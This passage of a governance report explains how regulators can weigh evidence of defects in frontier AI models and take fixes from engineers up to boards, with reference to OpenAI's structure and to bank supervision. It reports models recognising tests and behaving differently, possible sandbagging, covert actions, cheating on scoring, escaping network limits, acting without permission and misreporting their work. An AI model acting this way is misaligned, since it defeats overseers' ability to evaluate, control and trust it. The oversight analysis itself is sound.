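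The audits Brundage and colleagues propose would go further than a repeated test. Auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as the model's internals, training processes and governance records. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second, which relies less on what the company says, is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, a regulator can't treat a clean audit as proof that a developer has hidden nothing. A finding can go out of date within days or weeks as the model changes, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. A developer may be right to object that the regulator tested an old version, but the regulator can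 resolve the objection by testing the new one.

Incident reports are harder to dismiss as artificial than test results, because something went wrong outside a test. But somebody has to notice the incident first, which took Anthropic months with its earliest break-ins. A report of one incident also doesn't show how many times the model did the same task safely.

Internal documents are the best evidence for telling an honest dispute from delay, since they can show what a company knew and when. If its engineers reproduced the defect in March, its executives can't credibly call it unproven in May. But documents can also mislead, because an employee who sent an alarmed email may have misread the data, and a company that expects a demand for documents may write less down.

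Talking to staff helps fill the gaps, but outside assessors may not be able to publish what they hear. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo Research. Apollo's terms, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. A regulator that can compel documents doesn't depend on the developer's permission in this way, which is a good reason to use that power early.

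### Models that suspect a test

A further weakness of all tests is that models increasingly recognise them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

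That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's narrower measure counts only cases where the model's internal signs of test awareness seem to shape a concrete choice. Such cases appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, both of which a regulator would need to know.

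It isn't obvious how a model's behaviour changes when it thinks somebody is checking. The usual fear is that it behaves better, and *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a case of this. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

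OpenAI's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite when they compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Infobae reports that the models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. When models correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

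Developers will therefore sometimes be able to say that a model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real, but this defence is weaker than it sounds. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides that real people are fake is also dangerous.

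Test awareness casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's worry that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, when they recognise a test of dangerous abilities. Even an honest developer can be wrong about whether its fix worked. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* explains that the training also made the model more explicit about suspecting a test, and that covert actions rose again when the researchers removed such thoughts from its reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model suspecting it was being tested. Logs of real use are the best check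 on this, and usually only the developer has them.

### How sure the regulator needs to be

A regulator can almost never be certain that a defect is real, so it has to compare two mistakes. It can wait while a real defect does harm, or it can order a company to fix something that isn't broken. Let p be the probability that the defect is real. The regulator should act when

p × (harm per week × weeks of delay) > (1 − p) × cost of a mistaken order

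Here "weeks of delay" means how much longer the defect would last without the order. In the coding agent example, with invented numbers, a real defect would do 20 million of harm a week and the developer would otherwise take four weeks to deal with it, so waiting would cost 80 million. Suspending the agent by mistake would cost 60 million. The expected costs are equal when p is 60/(60 + 80), or about 0.43, so the regulator should suspend the agent only if it thinks the defect is at least about 43% likely to be real. An unnecessary demand for documents might cost only 2 million, which would lower the threshold to 2/(2 + 80), or about 0.02.

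Now suppose the only evidence is one test by one outside group, and the regulator puts p at 0.2. A suspension would avoid an expected 16 million of harm but risk an expected 48 million in unnecessary costs, so it isn't justified. The demand for documents would risk only an expected 1.6 million in unnecessary costs.

That comparison slightly overstates the value of the demand, because documents don't stop harm by themselves. If they take a week to arrive and then settle the question, the regulator can prevent only the remaining three weeks of harm, or 60 million. The threshold then rises from 0.02 to about 0.03, still far below 0.2.

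Better evidence can change the answer quickly. Suppose a second laboratory would reproduce a real defect 80% of the time, but would get the same result 20% of the time if there were no defect. A successful replication then raises p from 0.2 to 0.5, which is enough for a suspension. If the second laboratory copies the first one's test, errors included, it might get the same false result 60% of the time, and p would rise only to 0.25. Replication with a different test is therefore much stronger evidence.

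The threshold for a suspension also depends on the expected delay. When the fix is one week away, the threshold is 0.75, so a regulator should usually let a cooperative developer finish. It falls to 0.27 when the fix is eight weeks away. If a developer has already missed two deadlines, the regulator has reason to expect a longer delay and needs less proof to act.

These figures are only as reliable as the estimates behind them, and the developer will often supply the estimate of what a mistaken order would cost. If it persuades the regulator that the cost is 600 million instead of 60 million, the threshold rises from 0.43 to 0.88. The regulator should ask for the sales figures behind the claim and check whether a narrower order, such as blocking one tool, would work as well at lower cost. The calculation also doesn't replace the legal test, so the European Commission would still need its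 "serious and substantiated concern".

The rule fails when nobody can estimate the harm. If the defect might cost anything from 2 million to 200 million a week, the threshold for a suspension lies somewhere between 0.88 and 0.07, a range too wide to guide a decision. The problem is worse when the harm is irreversible. If a defect could cause a catastrophe costing 100 billion, a probability of about 1 in 1,700 would be enough to justify the suspension, and nobody can tell that from 1 in 17,000. Almost any allegation would justify a suspension, including one made up by a competitor. A regulator facing that kind of risk needs some minimum evidence, such as a replicated result or a convincing account of how the catastrophe would happen. It should also prefer orders it can reverse, because it can lift a mistaken suspension within days.

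### The developer's best case

A developer acting in good faith can still make three strong arguments against a fix: that the test was unrepresentative, that the fix would cause new failures, and that the whole industry has the same problem.

In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The simulated network also had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results did not prove that AI can reliably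 break into any well-protected organisation, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

All of these claims could be right. AISI measured what the models can do without safeguards, which matters if somebody steals a model or gets around its protections. OpenAI described what an ordinary customer can get the product to do. A regulator should say which risk it is worried about. If it is worried about ordinary use of the product, it can repeat the test on the released version with the safeguards on, and ask for logs of real use. A developer that objects to the original test but won't allow a more realistic one has a much weaker case.

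The worry about new failures is also reasonable, because changes to a model often have side effects. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and it had to adjust which high-risk requests they refuse. These were new models, not safety fixes, but retraining a model to fix a defect carries a similar risk. In the work on covert actions, the researchers added training examples to stop the model from refusing normal requests.

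When a developer objects that a fix could cause new failures, a regulator can specify the result it wants and leave the method to the developer. It can also let the company try the fix on a small share of users first, or accept a limit outside the model, such as removing a permission, which is less likely to affect the model's other behavior. The developer should have to say which new failure it expects and how bad it would be, because accepting the mere possibility of side effects as a reason to refuse would rule out every fix.

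The complaint about unfair treatment depends on how other companies' models do on the same test. AISI found cheating in all five models it tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues saw results similar to Mythos 5's in other developers' models. But the security startup Gray Swan found large differences between models when it measured how often they exploit flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Claude Fable 5.2 was at 4.1%, though peralice's experiment suggests some of its good behaviour could come from recognising tests. Gray Swan thinks the rate should be very close to zero because agents get such chances many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to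 larger problems*.

Before escalating against a company, a regulator can run the same test on every major developer's model. If that company's model does far worse than the rest, the company has no grounds to complain of being singled out. If all the models have the defect, the regulator should send every developer the same finding with the same deadline, so that the first to comply doesn't lose customers to rivals that haven't. The original company must still fix its model, and if the danger is urgent, it may have to start before the others receive the finding.

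## Who inside a developer can order a fix

A finding that holds up against the developer's objections still has to reach someone who can act on it. In the coding agent example, an engineering manager can probably block the agent's access to stored passwords the same day. Retraining the model uses computing time that other teams want, so the head of research has to agree. Delaying a release costs revenue, so the chief executive usually decides. Only the board can overrule a chief executive who refuses, and if the board won't do so, only whoever appoints the directors can replace them.

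A regulator should first contact the most junior person who can order the fix. That person understands the evidence and can act fastest, and if they refuse, the regulator can still go to someone above them. A regulator that writes to the board about a faulty safeguard may wait weeks while the directors consult the engineering manager who could have ordered the fix.

Contacting someone too low in the company to order the fix also wastes time, as happened with the May warning inside OpenAI. The regulator can ask its contact, "Can you order this yourself, and by when?" If somebody else has to approve the fix, the regulator should write to that person. Job titles are a poor guide, because a safety officer can block a release at one company and only give advice at another. The regulator should also go one level higher if the person who could order the fix would be admitting their own mistake by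 doing so.

### OpenAI's executives

At OpenAI, people below the board made most of the decisions to stop work in 2026. Since July the safety department has reported to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Saachi Jain became head of safety after Johannes Heidecke resigned. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the merger of research and safety by saying it gives safety engineers a say earlier in a model's development. That argument is reasonable, but the merger also makes one executive responsible for both the progress of research and the decision to interrupt it.

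Glaese has stopped research at least once. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her telling researchers, in effect, that their work would stay stopped until the new safety requirements were met. On 20 September, a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's rule allows 30 minutes for the most severe alerts, so either this alert was not in that category or somebody took five times as long as the rule allows.

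OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and then described its actions inaccurately. Jain explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A regulator with evidence of a defect in an OpenAI model should therefore probably start with Jain or Glaese. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

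Authority above the safety department is harder to trace. OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, that assesses risks and advises the company's leaders. It also described a board committee that can delay a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is less definite. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to customers, but says only that the advisory group "may" review the decisions and that the board committee may oversee them.

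Outsiders can't be sure which teams exist inside a developer. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI says the team still exists. A regulator's first request to a developer could usefully include a current list of who can stop which activities.

OpenAI's commitments about these roles also differ in legal force. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compared two of the company's safety documents. The older Preparedness Framework makes the advisory group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, omits this responsibility. So OpenAI could weaken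 the advisory group without breaking the document that California can most easily enforce.

### The Foundation's power over the company

OpenAI took its present form in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, let the restructuring go ahead only after it accepted 20 requirements. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that states rarely intervene like this, and that when they do, it usually concerns nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*).

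Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only it can decide to give up.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the ordinary shares and Microsoft about 27%. If each share carries one vote, dismissing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the shares it doesn't own (66.7 out of 74). It would also need Microsoft's votes, because the other shareholders together held only 47%. A director who annoys investors by insisting on a fix is therefore fairly safe for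 now, though new share sales could dilute the Foundation's stake.

On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. So a director can't properly reject a fix because it would hurt sales, and a regulator can cite the rule to any director who tries. But a director who wants a quick release can get around the rule fairly easily by arguing that staying ahead of less careful competitors serves humanity. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

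The strongest safety power at OpenAI belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even when the release meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. The committee's chair, machine learning professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

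The agreement refers to halting the *release* of a model or system, which wouldn't have helped with the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The committee's remit also covers how the company develops models, so it could presumably order a training run to stop. But the September 2024 resolution that defines its powers is not public.

### What the attorneys general can still do

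The two states kept some oversight of OpenAI. Senior people from the company must be available to California's attorney general every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker appointment rights or a move out of California. It must also warn the attorney general of any material change to the safety committee's authority. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

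Delaware's attorney general also represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under state law, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are all of humanity. Kathy Jennings can therefore sue the Foundation's directors if they neglect their duties, even if no shareholder has lost money. "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to," Jennings said in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*. California sued first, filing a complaint in November against both the Foundation and the company in which it blames an internal culture of putting growth before safety.

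These commitments have two gaps for a regulator with an urgent safety finding. They guarantee meetings with senior company staff and the Mission and Strategy Committee, but don't require the safety committee's chair to attend. They also let California hire experts at the Foundation's expense only to review transactions that require the 21 days' notice, so the state would have to pay if its attorney general wanted an expert to examine an escaped model.

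### Whether anyone uses these powers

OpenAI's board used its biggest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with its members. He returned five days later, and several of the directors who had opposed him left (Los Angeles Times, *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition*, 2025). The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't make the decision last once the staff objected.

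Directors and executives have since described Altman's resistance to the board's oversight in testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought Altman was telling the truth, she said no, as reported by Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Musk runs a competitor and wanted Altman off the board, so his lawyers were looking for damaging testimony, but Murati gave hers under oath. If a chief executive tells a regulator that the lawyers or the safety team have approved something, the regulator should ask to see the approval.

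Smaller powers seem to work better. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. At other times its questions had delayed a model before the final review. Like the regulator that can only take a television station off the air, a board that can only dismiss the chief executive has little influence over an ordinary release date, while a committee that can ask for two more weeks of testing has more. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevented anything serious.

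Little is publicly known about the committee's role in the 2026 incidents. It oversaw the review after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told it about several earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Mint's account of the September pauses doesn't mention the committee either, so it may have been closely involved in those decisions or learned of them afterwards.

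The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The agreement with California doesn't mention committee staff, but it obliges the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what that means, the Foundation's board decides, so the Foundation could demand a full-time technical staff for the committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, treats the apparent lack of staff as a possible breach of the agreement. But if the Foundation hasn't demanded staff, that is its own choice, and the attorneys general could fairly ask its directors why.

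Overlapping board membership may explain some of this reluctance. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation had to vote on removing the company's board for ignoring a safety problem, most of its directors would be voting on their own removal. OpenAI requires these directors to attend annual training on their separate duties, but this training is unlikely to help much in a crisis. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

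The one improvement since the summer came on 9 September, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. His appointment came about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano can observe the company's board meetings but can't vote there. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published the day he was appointed, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If a regulator's finding stalled among the executives, he and Kolter would at least give the regulator a hearing.

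### Other developers

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it has a trust instead of a foundation. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors, but they can't stop a model themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic disclosed when it announced the arrangement in 2023. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to release a model, and they inform the board and the trust. The officer is therefore an obvious first person to send an order to. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so one person is responsible for both research and safety, much as at OpenAI.

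Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a conventional corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. Its Frontier Safety Framework refers to several internal councils that may review a dangerous model, but doesn't specify which person makes the final decision. A regulator would probably do best to write to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and ask. Alphabet's board also oversees a search engine, a video site and a cloud business, so it has many matters to consider besides a warning about one model.

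Meta's structure is simpler because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of shareholder votes. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, can presumably order most fixes, but Zuckerberg can overrule him and nobody in the company can overrule Zuckerberg. Not For Private Gain notes that Meta's models, too, have broken into other organisations' systems, so Meta needs a working chain of command as much as any other developer.

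Much the same is true of xAI, which Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. A dominant owner can help in an emergency, because one telephone call can stop a model. But the decision to order a fix then depends on one person's judgement, and eventually on a successor's. Altman testified that OpenAI's co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to the company if he controlled it and then died, and that Musk said he might pass it on to his children. This is an opponent's account of an old conversation, but a nuclear regulator would not accept that answer from a plant's operator.

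| Developer | Structure | Who can halt a release | Who outside can reach that person | First addressee | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company under a nonprofit foundation | Senior executives; the Foundation's safety committee | Both attorneys general, through agreed access; the EU AI Office | Head of safety, then the committee's chair | Nine of 11 Foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
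| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; a trust can elect most directors | Chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board | The EU AI Office; state attorneys general; the trustees, informally | Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer also helps lead research |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | DeepMind's and Google's chief executives | The EU AI Office; state attorneys general | DeepMind's chief executive | Several councils and no single responsible officer |
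| Meta | Corporation under a controlling shareholder | Head of AI; Zuckerberg | The EU AI Office; state attorneys general | Head of AI | Nobody inside can overrule Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, under a dominant owner | Musk | The EU AI Office; state attorneys general | Musk or a named deputy | Everything depends on one person |

Only OpenAI has promised to meet regularly with a state about how it pursues a public mission. With other developers, a state has to rely on its ordinary powers, such as subpoenas.

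### Making somebody responsible

Regulators should know who in a company is responsible for a risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks companies to assign four jobs. A board committee or similar body must oversee how the company handles systemic risk. Senior managers must be responsible for managing that risk, including responding to serious incidents. A chief risk officer or similar must support and monitor those managers. Someone independent, such as the head of internal audit, must assure the board that the process works. Companies must give these people enough authority and resources, and must describe who does what in the safety framework they send to the AI Office.

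At OpenAI, the safety committee fits the first job, Glaese the second and the advisory group roughly the third. It is less clear who does the fourth. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office can still ask Meta the same questions in a request for information, but if Meta's reply is vague, the office has to work out the answers itself.

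Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, argued for the fourth job, internal auditor, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first published in 2023. Internal auditors, which banks have long had, are employees who report to the board instead of to the executives whose work they check. Schuett argues that they could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

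Such a team might have helped at OpenAI. An auditor reading the incident logs in June could have told the safety committee that agents kept getting onto the internet, regardless of how the executives interpreted it. The auditor might also have misread the logs, as OpenAI's own responders did. Auditors are good at checking whether people followed a procedure, but they are less good at noticing that it doesn't cover a danger nobody has seen before, and few of them know enough about AI to challenge a research team.

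Delaware law gives directors their own reason to want this information. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, about illegal payments by a health care company, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of serious problems. They breach their duty if they don't try, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings.

For years almost no shareholder won on this basis. That changed somewhat in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit proceed because food safety was the most important risk an ice cream company had. In 2021 another Delaware judge applied the same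 reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board also had no committee for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

At both Blue Bell and OpenAI, the warnings stopped below the board. But OpenAI does have a safety committee, and directors who have set up a committee usually win these cases unless someone proves they knew about the danger and did nothing. The duty is therefore most useful to a regulator before any lawsuit. One reason to send a board a written finding is that its directors can then no longer say that nobody told them.

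The duty is a weak remedy because shareholders bring the suits, any damages go to the company, and the litigation takes years. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Delaware's cases don't bind its directors.

### When the hierarchy blocks a warning

Sometimes the people who know about a defect can't get anyone above them to listen. Whistleblower channels let them go around their managers, so that a regulator learns both what the defect is and who refused to fix it.

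California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and brief its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses.

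The main advantage of the quarterly briefing is that it bypasses a manager who would prefer to keep quiet, but it may be too slow. At OpenAI, the break-in came less than two months after the May warning, so a briefing at the end of a quarter could easily have come too late or only just in time. The protection is also narrow. It doesn't cover an engineer outside the safety teams, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the authorities. And "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about a coding agent that steals passwords would have to argue that it could lead to harm on that scale.

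The EU AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with an AI provider can use it to send information anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can ask follow-up questions through the same encrypted channel. The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A researcher in San Francisco would probably benefit less from that protection than from the anonymity, because a European law won't easily reverse a dismissal in California.

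OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in the autumn of 2026 exposed a gap in these rules. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni said that board members and senior executives had known about his talks with other organisations. Wang said that an executive's email had stayed in her inbox because the IT department failed to remove it after she asked.

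This is the employees' account, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss. Either way, SB 53 doesn't protect employees for talking to an outside evaluator such as METR. Yet safety staff talk to evaluators far more often than to an attorney general, and evaluators are better placed to understand a technical warning. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clearly explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Until it does, the cautious choice for a worried employee is to go directly to the attorney general, which turns a technical question into a legal one much earlier than necessary.

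## Taking a finding from technical staff to executives and the board

The most junior person who can order a fix may refuse, or agree and then do nothing. Going over that person's head is awkward, and an official who gets on well with a company's engineers will be tempted to give them another week. Escalating is easier if both sides know in advance who gets the next letter and what would trigger it.

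### Five steps from an engineer to the board

| Step | What the regulator sends | What should come back | What justifies the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical finding, to the person who runs the system | The defect, the harm it could do, and everything needed to reproduce it | A successful reproduction or a specific objection | Silence, or agreement with no plan |
| Owner and deadline, to the same person | A request for one named owner, a date for a temporary limit and a date for the permanent fix | A written plan, then evidence that each part works | A missed date without a good reason, or an owner who lacks the authority |
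| Executive letter, to whoever controls the budget or the release | One page on the risk, the dates missed and the decision needed | A signed decision, with reasons if it is a refusal | Refusal, or another missed date |
| Formal notice, to the board | The legal basis, the correspondence so far, the result required and the likely sanction | A reply that the directors have approved, with their own check on the fix | No reply, or one that only repeats what management said |
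| Personal attestation, by a named executive | A statement to sign about what the company changed and how it tested the change | The signed statement and the evidence for it | Refusal to sign, or signs that the statement is false |

Suppose the regulator sends its finding about the coding agent on a Monday, and by Wednesday the engineering manager has reproduced the defect. The manager promises to block the agent's access to stored passwords by Friday and to retrain the model within six weeks. If the block isn't in place by Friday, the regulator should write to the responsible executive the following Monday rather than wait out the six weeks, because the company has already missed a deadline that was easy to meet.

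The sender should use the letter to the executive to ask for one decision, such as whether the agent keeps its access to passwords during the retraining. An executive can decide that in a day without understanding the test. In the notice to the board, the sender should ask who checked the fix and whether that person reports to the executive who was late with it.

The attestation comes last because it concerns the truth of the company's answers. An executive who has to sign a statement will usually ask the engineers for proof first, and prompting that check is the main reason to require a signature. If the executive won't sign, the regulator has no one left to write to and should move to legal sanctions.

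An honest dispute about the evidence shouldn't trigger any of these steps while a joint test is under way. A testing institute without legal powers can take the first three steps and write to the directors, but it can't make them reply.

### How bank supervisors escalate

The best-documented version of this sequence comes from US bank supervision, in which officials with access to inside information oversee banks continuously and have discretion to act on what they learn. Examiners read internal reports and question staff throughout the year. When examiners at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, find an important problem, they issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must fix within a reasonable time. For urgent problems, they issue a "matter requiring immediate attention". The Federal Reserve (2022) explained in a letter to Silicon Valley Bank that an ordinary matter stays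 open until examiners confirm the fix, and that they may make it an urgent one if the bank is slow.

The next step is enforcement, which usually moves from informal to formal action, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Informal action often means a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank commits to specific changes. Formal action means a written agreement, a cease-and-desist order or a fine. Examiners also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A rating of 3 generally leads to informal action, and a 4 or 5 to formal action.

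A second GAO report, from November 2024, describes a case at a small bank where the sequence worked. Examiners from the bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of three federal banking regulators, first listed several concerns, including weak risk assessments. About three months later they inspected the bank's financial technology business, found two violations of law, required a written plan and warned the bank of the consequences. The bank didn't follow its plan and kept expanding the business, so the OCC took formal action.

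The OCC gives a bank 30 days to submit a plan for addressing a concern and, where possible, proposes any enforcement action within 180 days of starting the inspection. About 72% of the concerns it issued between January 2018 and May 2023 closed within two years. A frontier developer may replace its models several times in two years, so an AI regulator would have to work much faster.

### What went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank

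Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

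The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank counted 54 findings since 2019, of which 31 were still open when the bank failed. Twelve of those were urgent, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out deposits), two of them urgent; considered a lower governance rating but decided they needed more evidence |
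| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's ratings and told it to expect a memorandum of understanding |
| December 2022 | Warned senior colleagues in a memo that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting the memorandum when the bank failed |

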